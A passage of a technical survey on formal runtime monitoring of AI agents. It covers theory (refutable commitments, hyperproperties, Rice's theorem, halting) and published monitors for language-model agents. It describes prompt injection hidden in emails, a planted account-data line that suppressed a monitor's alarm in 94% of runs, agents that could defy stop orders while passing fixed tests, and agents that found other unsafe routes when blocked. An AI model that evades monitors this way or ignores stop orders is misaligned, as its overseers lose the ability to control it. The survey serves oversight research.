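The proof also works for B if the agent is busy with other things. If N steps pass without a report, the agent is in a loop that contains no report. B then has an implicit deadline, and under these assumptions it is completely monitorable.

Unfortunately, a computer with M bits of memory can have 2ᴹ states. At a billion steps per second, the monitor would have to wait this long:

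| Memory | Number of states | Time for that many steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | about a microsecond |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |

Eighty bits is ten letters of ordinary text. A language model's text window might hold 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), each drawn from 100,000 possibilities. The window alone would then hold about 1.7 million bits.

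A monitor that can read the agent's memory may not have to wait so long. It can save a copy of the memory and compare later states with it, replacing the copy at ever longer intervals. If a later state matches the copy and the agent has not filed the report in between, the monitor has proved the loop, perhaps after a few steps. The monitor must be able to read all of the memory that changes, since two states that differ in a single bit may lead to different behaviour.

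The argument fails if the agent receives new input. If request 3 arrives, it may take the agent out of its loop, and the agent may then file the report. The proof shows only that the agent will do nothing until somebody contacts it, so the office should send a reminder instead of waiting. A clock that the agent can read and a source of random numbers are also inputs. Most language-model agents choose their words partly at random, so they may do nothing the first time they reach a state and act the next time.

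If the agent's surroundings are also deterministic and finite, the office can treat the agent and its surroundings as one system. The same argument then applies, but the number of states is the agent's number multiplied by that of its surroundings.

### Rules that compare runs

Some rules cannot be judged from any single run, however much of it the monitor sees. Consider this one:

(G) Whether a request comes from client X or client Y makes no difference to the agent's answer.

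Suppose the log shows that the agent refused X's request for a refund at 10:00 and granted the same request from Y at 10:20. The agent may still have treated X and Y equally, for example by refusing all refunds before 10:15. Any log of requests and answers is consistent with an agent that would have given the same answers in the same order whoever had asked. Such an agent keeps G, so no single log can refute G.

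Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) provides the theory for such rules. A commitment is a set of runs, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, so it classifies whole agents, each represented by all the runs it can produce. The observer in the paper can reset the system at any time and start a new run, so the evidence at any moment is a finite set of logs, which can grow when a run continues or the observer starts another.

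Two logs are enough to refute G for a deterministic agent. The office starts the agent twice from the same state and sends it the same requests at the same times, changing only the client's name. If the answers differ, the name caused the difference, and no further run can change that conclusion. The office resets the agent between runs because an agent that remembers X's request might treat Y's differently for that reason alone. If the agent answers partly at random, the difference may be due to chance, so the office needs samples and error rates.

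Clarkson and Schneider call a rule k-safety if every violation can be shown with at most k finite logs. Showing a violation takes one log for an ordinary refutable commitment and two for G. Their example for larger k is a system that splits a secret into k shares and must never reveal all of them across its runs. If each run reveals a different share, it takes all k logs to show the violation.

They also prove that checking a k-safety rule is equivalent to checking an ordinary refutable commitment on k copies of the system running side by side. For G, the office can run a second copy of the agent that receives Y's name wherever the original receives X's. The rule "the two always give the same answer" is refutable on the combined log.

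No finite set of logs can show that an agent has broken certain other rules. Suppose the agent's average response time over all its runs must be at most 10 minutes. However slow the observed runs were, the agent might have another run with enough quick answers to bring the average down. Clarkson and Schneider class such a rule as hyperliveness, the counterpart of liveness for sets of runs. A limit on the longest response time in each run, by contrast, is an ordinary refutable commitment.

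Removing some of an agent's possible runs can also make it break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, chosen arbitrarily. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If somebody removes the first two options, the system always outputs the secret. But removing runs never makes an agent break an ordinary commitment, because the remaining runs still keep it.

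For some comparisons, the monitor needs the agent's program. Data minimality is the rule that a system should ask only for data it needs. Stucki (2020), in *Gray-box Monitorability of Hyperproperties*, states a version for systems with several inputs, which roughly requires that any two different values of an input lead to different outputs in some circumstances. If the office agent asks clients for their date of birth and two dates produce the same answer, the rule may still hold, because the dates might lead to different answers for a client with a larger order. To find a violation, the monitor must establish that no such case exists.

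*Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) uses a model of the program's possible paths and a solver that searches for inputs meeting given conditions. The rule is undecidable in general, so no such monitor can succeed for every program, but this approach can still find violations that could not be proved from any collection of logs alone.

### Promises that nobody has called on

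Suppose the agent makes a seventh commitment:

(H) If somebody orders the agent to stop, it halts within a minute.

H has a deadline and is refutable, but the office log contains no stop order. Until the first order arrives, an agent that would obey it and one that would ignore it can produce exactly the same log. If no order ever arrives, both agents satisfy H, even over an endless run. The log records only what the agent did, so the office can't learn from it whether the agent would obey a stop order.

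The monitor therefore has to cause the trigger. If it sends a stop order at 10:00 and the agent is still running after 10:01, the agent has broken H. If the agent halts in time, it has passed one test, in the state it was in when the order arrived. It might obey while idle but not in the middle of a payment. If the agent is small and deterministic, the office could in principle reset it to each of its states and send the order in each one.

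An agent can evade a test schedule that is fixed in advance. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers a checker that inspects a finite set of inputs at each stage and approves any agent that handles them correctly. For every such checker, there is a sequence of agents that always pass but mishandle every input outside the inspected set. The proof constructs each agent from the list of inputs the checker is about to inspect.

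Random tests prevent this construction, because nobody can build the agent around a list of tests that does not exist yet. As with the silence test for B₁₀, if each test has at least a fixed chance of exposing a defiant agent, enough tests will almost certainly expose it. An agent that ignores stop orders only in one rare situation would probably still pass.

Tests can also do harm. A stop order may interrupt an answer that is due, and starting a fire to see whether the agent calls the fire brigade would be dangerous. The office can instead test a copy of the agent with simulated tools, but it then has to know that the copy behaves like the original and can't tell the simulation from a real emergency.

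### Events that never reach the log

If the agent makes a payment by telephone and nobody records it, the log looks the same as if there had been no payment. A monitor may still be able to infer the payment from its effects if it knows what they are. Bollig illustrates this with four small systems, each of which either runs normally forever or has one hidden error. In the office, with a status message expected at every step, they correspond to the following cases:

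| Known effect of an unlogged payment | What the monitor can infer |
|---|---|
| a bank notice appears two steps later | the payment, after two steps |
| nothing visible changes | nothing, ever |
| the status message for that step is missing | the payment, at once |
| a bank notice appears at some later step | the payment, after an unknown delay |

In the first case, the absence of a notice also rules out any unlogged payment made more than two steps ago. In the last case, it never rules out an unlogged payment, because the notice might still be on its way.

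These inferences depend on the bank sending a notice after every unlogged payment and at no other time. If the monitor has no information about the effects of unlogged payments, it can never reach a verdict on a ban on them, although a complete log could show that the ban was broken. The office could fix this by sending all payments through one recorded channel or comparing the log with the bank's records, but not by improving the formula for the ban. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, by Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, uses assumptions in a similar way to predict whether a partly visible system will break rules with time limits.

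### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even with an agent's complete program, there is no general method for settling every question about its behavior. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns only what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't.

The proof for commitment A uses an agent that silently runs an arbitrary program M and, if M ever stops, makes an unapproved payment. This agent breaks A if and only if M stops. An algorithm that could decide for every agent whether it keeps A could therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) had used a similar construction for the question of whether a program would harm people.

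The theorem still allows a proof that a particular agent keeps A. It also allows a checker that is never wrong but sometimes answers "don't know", and it doesn't apply to questions about the code itself, such as whether the program is shorter than 100 lines. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. That may be true of some questions about such a system, but others can still be easy to answer. For example, if the system can pay only through a device that refuses unapproved payments, A holds however complicated the rest of the system is.

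The limit on analysing programs is separate from the limit on reading logs:

| Commitment and agent | Deciding from the program | Deciding from the log alone |
|---|---|---|
| A, any program | no algorithm works for all programs | a monitor detects every violation |
| C, a program with a few hundred states | an algorithm can decide | no log earns a verdict |
| C, any program | no algorithm works for all programs | no log earns a verdict |
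| E, a program with a fixed limit on its steps and inputs | an algorithm can decide | every run earns a verdict |

In the first row, the monitor needs only one bit of memory, although predicting the same violation can be impossible. In the second, even a monitor with unlimited computing power would fail, because the log doesn't contain the information it needs. Rice's theorem is about what algorithms can work out when the program is fully known. C is open on every log because the log doesn't determine what the agent will do later.

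### Agents that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita also extends Rice's theorem to agents that modify themselves. Suppose an update rule turns every program into its next version. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The proof treats "the update preserves the status" as one more property of what a program computes, and applies Rice's theorem to it. It makes these assumptions:

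- The update is an algorithm that always finishes.
- The new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour, not on how its code is written.
- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and is still unsafe after the update.
- The update makes at least one safe program unsafe.

The third assumption excludes A, since an agent that does nothing makes no unapproved payments. This is easy to fix, because the proof needs only an update that preserves the status of some programs and not of others. The second assumption is more restrictive, because two neural networks can behave identically but have different weights, and the same further training may change them differently.

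No algorithm can decide for all programs whether they will stay safe, but one may still decide this for a particular agent that keeps changing. The paper is therefore wrong to conclude that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, which would make the system narrow instead of general. Suppose the office agent rewrites itself every day but can pay only through a device that checks each approval and that the agent cannot alter. The office can then prove once that no version of the agent will ever make an unapproved payment.

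The same example counts against the paper's claim that an adequate supervisor of a general AI must itself be a general AI. A supervisor could need that much power if it had to predict everything the agent might do, but it only needs to store one bit to check payments as they happen.

The theorem rules out a universal test that the office could run before each update, so the office has to restrict the updates or check each new version separately. Gumbau Mezquita points out that with separate checks, a new version that starts work before its check has finished acts unchecked until then.

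### Agents that must halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem but conclude that developers should stop trying to verify arbitrary agents. They propose building agents from a few components with proven properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties. This method yields an unlimited number of agents that are proven to have those properties.

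They also want every agent to be guaranteed to halt. If a model always finishes its computation, a separate program can judge each output before release and replace any rejected output with a harmless default, so the combined system always satisfies the judge. The paper leaves open whether the judge captures what people want.

A token limit can make a single call to a language model halt, but an agent calls the model in a loop, which may never end even if each call does. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. The penalty would work only if the agent chose its actions by weighing it against the reward, whereas an outside counter works whatever the agent is trying to do.

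Their claim that guaranteed halting makes an agent's other properties decidable is too strong. Suppose an agent receives a whole number n, runs some program M for n steps, and makes an unapproved payment if M has stopped by then. This agent halts on every input, but it breaks A for some n if and only if M eventually stops, so no algorithm can decide for every M whether the agent ever breaks A. A fixed limit on the agent's total number of steps makes the question decidable, because the agent can then read only a limited amount of input and an algorithm can in principle try every case.

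Gumbau Mezquita instead objects that an algorithm can check any one finite system, but no algorithm can decide whether a rule holds in all of them, and an agent that modifies itself may turn into a system that nobody has checked. This is a fair concern about agents with no limits on their updates. It matters less for an office that runs one agent with a fixed amount of memory, because the office doesn't need a guarantee about every possible computer.

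Computing time is the greater obstacle for such an office. Melo and colleagues admit that a decidable question may still be intractable, and they suggest keeping the number of cases to something like 2⁸⁰ instead of 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Even 2⁸⁰ cases are too many to check at a billion per second. They also stress that halting does not make an agent aligned and only allows further checking.

A forced halt also helps a monitor with no other information about the agent. If the agent must shut down by a known time and the log records the shutdown, the monitor can decide by then whether the agent kept B, because an agent that has shut down without filing the report will never file it. But the agent can't answer requests that arrive after the shutdown, so the office would have to limit C to requests that arrive early enough, or pass the later ones to a new agent with its own shutdown time.

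## Where the views part in monitors for language-model agents

Several research groups built monitors for language-model agents in 2025 and 2026 and tested them mostly on simulated office and customer-service work. Many of these monitors are gates, which check each tool call, such as a refund or an email, before it runs. Others read the log after the agent has finished. The results bear on several points where the views above disagree.

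### Which rules the monitors check

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a gate called Agent-C. Its rule language includes these forms:

| Form | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Before | open a file before reading it | refutable |
| Forall | never delete the folder "/root" | refutable |
| Exists | create resource 456 at some point | confirmable |
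| Seq | use resource 123 and later dispose of it | confirmable |
| After | close every file after opening it | neither |

"After" is the response commitment C with files in place of requests, so no finite log can show whether it was kept or broken. Its presence suggests that people want to give agents duties with no deadline. But both policies that Kamath and colleagues work through restrict what the agent may do. The agent must identify a customer before looking up an order, and it may send a refund only to the original payment method or an existing gift card.

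Four other papers write out their rules:

- Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use 14. Five are general rules that ban a type of risky action, such as deleting or paying, unless an approval came earlier.
- Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, list four to show what their monitor can express, including "at most two transfers".
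- Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, uses six for an agent that repairs computer systems, for example that it needs a recent approval and a recent backup before a repair.
- Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, use four traffic rules for a self-driving car.

| Paper | Rules that forbid something | Duties with a deadline | Duties without a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
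| Kekatos and colleagues | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ferrando | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 3 | 0 |

All 28 rules are refutable, which supports the view that refutable commitments are the ones that matter in practice. But the people who built the monitors chose these rules, and they had good reason to choose rules that a monitor can check. Outside their list, Xiao and colleagues discuss a duty to confirm every refund, which has no deadline. A fairer count would start from policies that organisations wrote before anybody thought of monitoring them, and would have several people independently classify every sentence, including those that no current monitor can handle.

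A refutable rule can also be a poor detector of attacks. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other material the agent reads. For an agent based on GPT-4o, the five general rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also 36 of 123 runs without an attack (29.3%). On the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

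Most of these alarms were correct in that the agent had acted without an approval in the log. But no AgentDojo run contains an approval, because the user speaks only once, at the start, and has no chance to give one. The rules therefore flagged risky actions whether or not they did harm. In 52.5% of runs in τ-bench, a benchmark where a simulated customer keeps talking to the agent, the customer gave permission before the agent changed any records.

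More specific rules did better. One rule flags a payment only if the recipient never appeared in earlier account data. Replacing a rule against any unapproved payment with this narrower rule reduced alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, while detection of successful attacks fell only from 79.2% to 70.0%.

Xiao and colleagues obtained much better results with rules written for each domain. (Two of the three authors work for the company that publishes the monitor's code.) They used SOPBench, which tests whether an agent follows the operating procedures of seven businesses and public services, such as a bank and a library. Some tasks are permitted under the procedures and others are forbidden:

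| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| no procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| gate with formal rules | 90% | 98% |

The gap grew with the length of the procedure. With ten or more constraints, an agent that had the procedure in its instructions completed only 18% of the permitted tasks, because it refused too often. With the gate, the completion rate never fell below 77% at any number of constraints.

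### When the session ends

The verdict "open" applies only if the log may continue. But many language-model agents work in sessions, in which they receive a task, make some tool calls and stop. In linear temporal logic on finite traces, the finished session is the whole run. The operators keep their meaning but cover only the entries in the log. So ◇φ is false unless φ comes true by the last entry, and ○φ ("φ at the next moment") is false at the last entry because there is no next entry.

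○ also has a weak version, which is automatically true at the last entry. A requires that, from the moment after each payment, the agent not pay again without a new approval. A must use the weak version. With the ordinary ○, an agent whose last act was an approved payment would break A because nothing came afterwards.

On a finished run, every formula is either true or false. If the office log were a complete session that ended at 09:25, the verdicts would change as follows:

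| Commitment | If the log may continue | If the session is over |
|---|---|---|
| A | open | kept |
| B | open | broken |
| C | open | broken |
| D | broken | broken |
| E | open | broken |

Even C now gets a verdict. If requests come one at a time, a machine with two states is enough. It enters a waiting state when a request arrives and an idle state when the agent answers. The agent has kept C if the machine is idle at the end. For infinite runs, the same formula gave a monitor that always reported "open".

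Xiao and colleagues use this logic for rules they call contracts, which pair a guarantee by the agent with an assumption about its surroundings. During a session, a duty with no deadline stays pending, because no finite log can refute it. When the session is about to end, the monitor reminds the agent of every pending duty, and any duty still unmet at the end counts as a violation. The session's end affects the verdict only for duties with no deadline. They prove that if the assumption holds and the guarantee is refutable, the final verdict is a violation exactly when an earlier log in the session was already a bad prefix.

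Agent-C has a similar check. When the agent tries to finish, the gate adds an end marker to the log and tests whether the log can still satisfy the rules. If the agent has left a file open, the session ends with an error. Like the reminder, the check reveals the missing action but can't make the agent perform it.

Xiao and colleagues also describe a stricter duty that requires the agent to call a particular tool as its next action after a trigger. The gate rejects any other action, so the agent can only comply or stop. In effect, this replaces "eventually" with a deadline of one step.

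The end of a session is a deadline, but the agent often decides when the session ends. An agent that never finishes gets no final verdict unless the surrounding software limits its time or number of steps. The deadline can also be unfair, because if a request arrives as the last entry, the agent breaks C however fast it works.

The verdicts in the right-hand column are misleading because the office agent will be back tomorrow. E counts as broken although Friday hasn't come, and C counts as broken although the agent may answer request 2 in the next session. The office could pass unanswered requests on to the next session's monitor, but then C would be open every evening. Or it could set a daily deadline by requiring the agent to answer every request before each session ends.

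The monitor's memory also has to persist between sessions. In Xiao and colleagues' model, counters are kept per session, so an agent limited to two transfers could make twenty over ten sessions. A monitor for A that loses its approval bit overnight would raise a false alarm on Tuesday about a payment the manager approved on Monday evening.

For agents that do one job and stop, these designs support the view that undated promises need a deadline, namely the end of the session. They provide little evidence about agents that persist across sessions, because the benchmark tasks all end. A useful test would run agents for several weeks on duties that cross session boundaries. It would compare monitors that start afresh each session, carry duties over, or give every duty a date, and count the false alarms and the duties that agents never performed.

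### From messages to events

Kekatos and colleagues also applied their five rules to STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that each combine harmless-looking tool calls to cause harm. Four monitoring programs, one of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, all raised the same 347 alarms. This agreement is good evidence that the programs apply the rules correctly, but it doesn't show that the alarms were right, because all four read the same list of events, and someone first had to decide which tool calls count as payments or approvals.

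Kekatos and colleagues make that decision by looking for keywords in tool names. They compared the results with hand-made labels for 54 tool names. The keyword method found 84% of the hand-made labels, and 90% of the labels it assigned were correct. The main label matched exactly for 47 of the 54 names.

Errors of this size noticeably affect the results. Across four ways of labelling the tools, the monitor detected between 69.0% and 79.9% of successful AgentDojo attacks and raised alarms on between 26.0% and 43.9% of harmless runs. In an early version, the keyword "ack" for approvals also matched unrelated tools in the Slack tasks, so the monitor treated calls to those tools as approvals. Fixing this mistake and a similar one raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%. A longer log would not have helped, because the keyword matches the same wrong tools every time they appear.

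Ferrando states exactly what the labelling must preserve. Let obs(u) be what the monitor receives when the log is u. An exact monitor is possible if and only if any two logs u and u′ with obs(u) = obs(u′) have the same correct verdict. If their correct verdicts differ, no monitor can get both right, because it receives the same input for each. If the condition holds, the monitor can give each observation the verdict shared by all the logs that produce it.

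In one of Ferrando's experiments, an agent may send a report about an incident only after somebody has approved a report for that incident. The agent made eight requests to send a report, and six broke a rule. With complete observations, the monitors blocked those six and allowed the other two. When Ferrando removed the incident labels, approval for incident A followed by a report on incident B looked the same as approval and a report for A, and one forbidden report went out. Without access to the approvals, the monitor blocked both permitted reports.

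Leaving out irrelevant events can also change a verdict. One of Ferrando's rules requires an approval within the last six steps. Suppose the approval came eight steps ago, but three of the steps since then were diagnostic messages that the monitor never receives. The monitor then counts five steps and allows the action. This is another reason to measure deadlines with a clock instead of counting steps.

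The label "payment" must also distinguish an attempt from a completed payment. If a gate blocks an unapproved payment, the agent has tried to break A but has not broken it. A monitor that treats the attempt as a violation stays in the "broken" state and may block every later payment, including approved ones. Ferrando therefore separates the record of attempts from the record of effects. A gate can then refuse one request and allow a valid one later, while another monitor records the attempt for auditors.

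Attackers can exploit the labelling too. The rule about unknown recipients trusts any recipient that appears in what looks like account data. Kekatos and colleagues added one line in that format, naming the attacker's account, to 403 banking runs that the rule had flagged, and the alarm disappeared in 94% of them. They then changed the rule so that it trusts a recipient only if the name came back in reply to a lookup that the agent itself had made. After the change, none of the planted lines suppressed the alarm, and the rule caught as many of the original attacks as before, with no increase in alarms on harmless runs. An attacker who controls the account system could still get past it.

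Xiao and colleagues found a case where labelling hardly matters. Their rules caught 75.1% of 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs with violations. Correcting the most influential label, which records whether the forbidden action succeeded, raised this only to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining quarter to missing rules. However, the important facts in SOPBench are easy to read from the tool calls, so a monitor doesn't have to decide whether "fine, go ahead" in a message is an approval.

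Two results on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records with 301 labelled unsafe, show how much the choice of rules and labels matters. Kekatos and colleagues used five general rules that they had not written for this benchmark, and these flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Xiao and colleagues derived their rules from the benchmark's own list of risks. They caught 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of their alarms were correct.

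Someone also has to translate the written policy into a formula. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that when language models translated ordinary language into PDDL, a language for planning problems, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations on one benchmark had the right meaning. PDDL is not temporal logic, so the error rate for rules like A may be quite different. Xiao and colleagues translate each formula back into ordinary language so that a person can check it.

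On this point, the evidence favours the view that checking a log requires outside knowledge of what its entries mean and where they came from. The size of the problem for free text is still unclear. To measure it, people would have to label every message and tool call in a large set of real logs. Researchers could then run the same monitor on the human labels and on automatic ones, and count how many verdicts differ, with and without an attacker who writes some of the text.

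### Acting before the violation

Most of the monitors above act when an action provably breaks a rule, but ProbGuard, the monitor by Wang and colleagues, acts on a forecast. It describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. From recorded runs, it estimates the probability of moving from each situation to every other. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, so the estimated probability of that move is 16.85%.

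The method adds 1 to the count of every possible step from one situation to another before it calculates the probabilities, so that steps that never occurred in the recorded runs don't get a probability of zero. The monitor uses the resulting Markov chain to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe situation, and it intervenes when this probability falls below a chosen threshold.

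The monitor tracks a duty with a deadline as a countdown. For a limit of K steps, it moves from "idle" to "wait K" when the duty arises, then to "wait K − 1" and so on. If the agent acts in time, the monitor returns to "idle". If the agent hasn't acted at the step after "wait 0", the monitor enters a violation state, and the forecast is the probability of ever reaching that state. One countdown is enough for a car, because stopping once satisfies every outstanding duty to stop. The office would need a countdown for each request.

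Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven driving scenarios that each ended in a violation. The driving software combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. With a threshold of 30%, the monitor raised no false alarms and gave a median warning of about 6 seconds. The warnings ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, so in some scenarios the forecast came barely before the violation was proven. With a threshold of 70%, the median rose to almost 16 seconds. By comparison, REDriver, an earlier system that warns when the car comes close to breaking a rule, gave a median warning of 0.2 to 3.3 seconds, depending on its setting, and a monitor that waits for a bad prefix gives no advance warning.

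Wang and colleagues tested two responses to a monitor's forecast of unsafe behaviour by a language-model agent doing household tasks. Adding a warning to the agent's instructions reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agent completed 80.4% as many tasks as it did without a monitor. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with the warning.

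A monitor that acts on a forecast can flag agents that would never have done anything wrong. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the monitor intervenes because the probability of staying safe is 86% and the threshold is 90%. If the forecast is accurate, about 86 of every 100 such agents would have stayed safe without help. Intervening that often is acceptable if the monitor only reminds the agent to turn off the stove, but harder to justify if it ends the task.

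The forecast may also be wrong. Wang and colleagues give a formula for how many observations would guarantee an accurate model. For the driving scenarios, the formula contains a factor of at least 10¹⁴, but they built the models from 30 recorded runs per scenario. They say they were testing whether the warnings are useful, not trying to certify the models. The monitor also doesn't update its model while it runs, so the forecasts may become inaccurate when a developer changes the agent.

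For an agent that keeps running, the forecast needs a time limit. If each step carries a 0.1% risk, the chance of 1,000 safe steps is about 37%, and the chance of staying safe forever is zero. The office would have to ask for the probability that the agent stays safe for a fixed period, such as the next hour, which the method also allows.

Waiting for proof works well when the violation is an action that a gate can hold back, because the proof then arrives before the harm. Agent-C checks every tool call this way. On τ-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policies 77.4% of the time without the gate and 100% with it, and GPT-5 improved from 83.7% to 100%. A gate should produce perfect compliance if its rules match the policy. More surprisingly, the share of tasks the agents completed within the policy also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

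*Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a much less encouraging τ-bench study. The monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed under 5% of their tasks correctly and without a violation. When the monitor blocked one unsafe route, the agents found another. Agent-C prompts the model for another call after rejecting one, and the prompt may include an explanation of what went wrong. This could account for part of the difference. The survey rates the certainty of most of its main findings as very low, so neither result should be treated as typical.

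A monitor that waits for proof of a violation can also give some warning if the agent breaks a smaller rule first. In the AgentDojo recordings, the general rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, usually one call earlier. In another 17.7%, the alarm came only at that call, which is still early enough for a gate to block it.

The evidence therefore favours proof for actions that a gate can refuse, such as payments and refunds, and forecasts for collisions and missed deadlines, which proof comes too late to prevent. D belongs to the second group because a gate cannot answer request 2 for the agent, but a forecast at 09:17 could prompt the agent to answer it. To compare the two directly, researchers would give the same agents the same tasks and rules, and randomly assign each run to no monitor, a gate, a forecast or both. They would have to count prevented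 harm, completed tasks and needless interventions, and repeat the measurement after an update to the agent.
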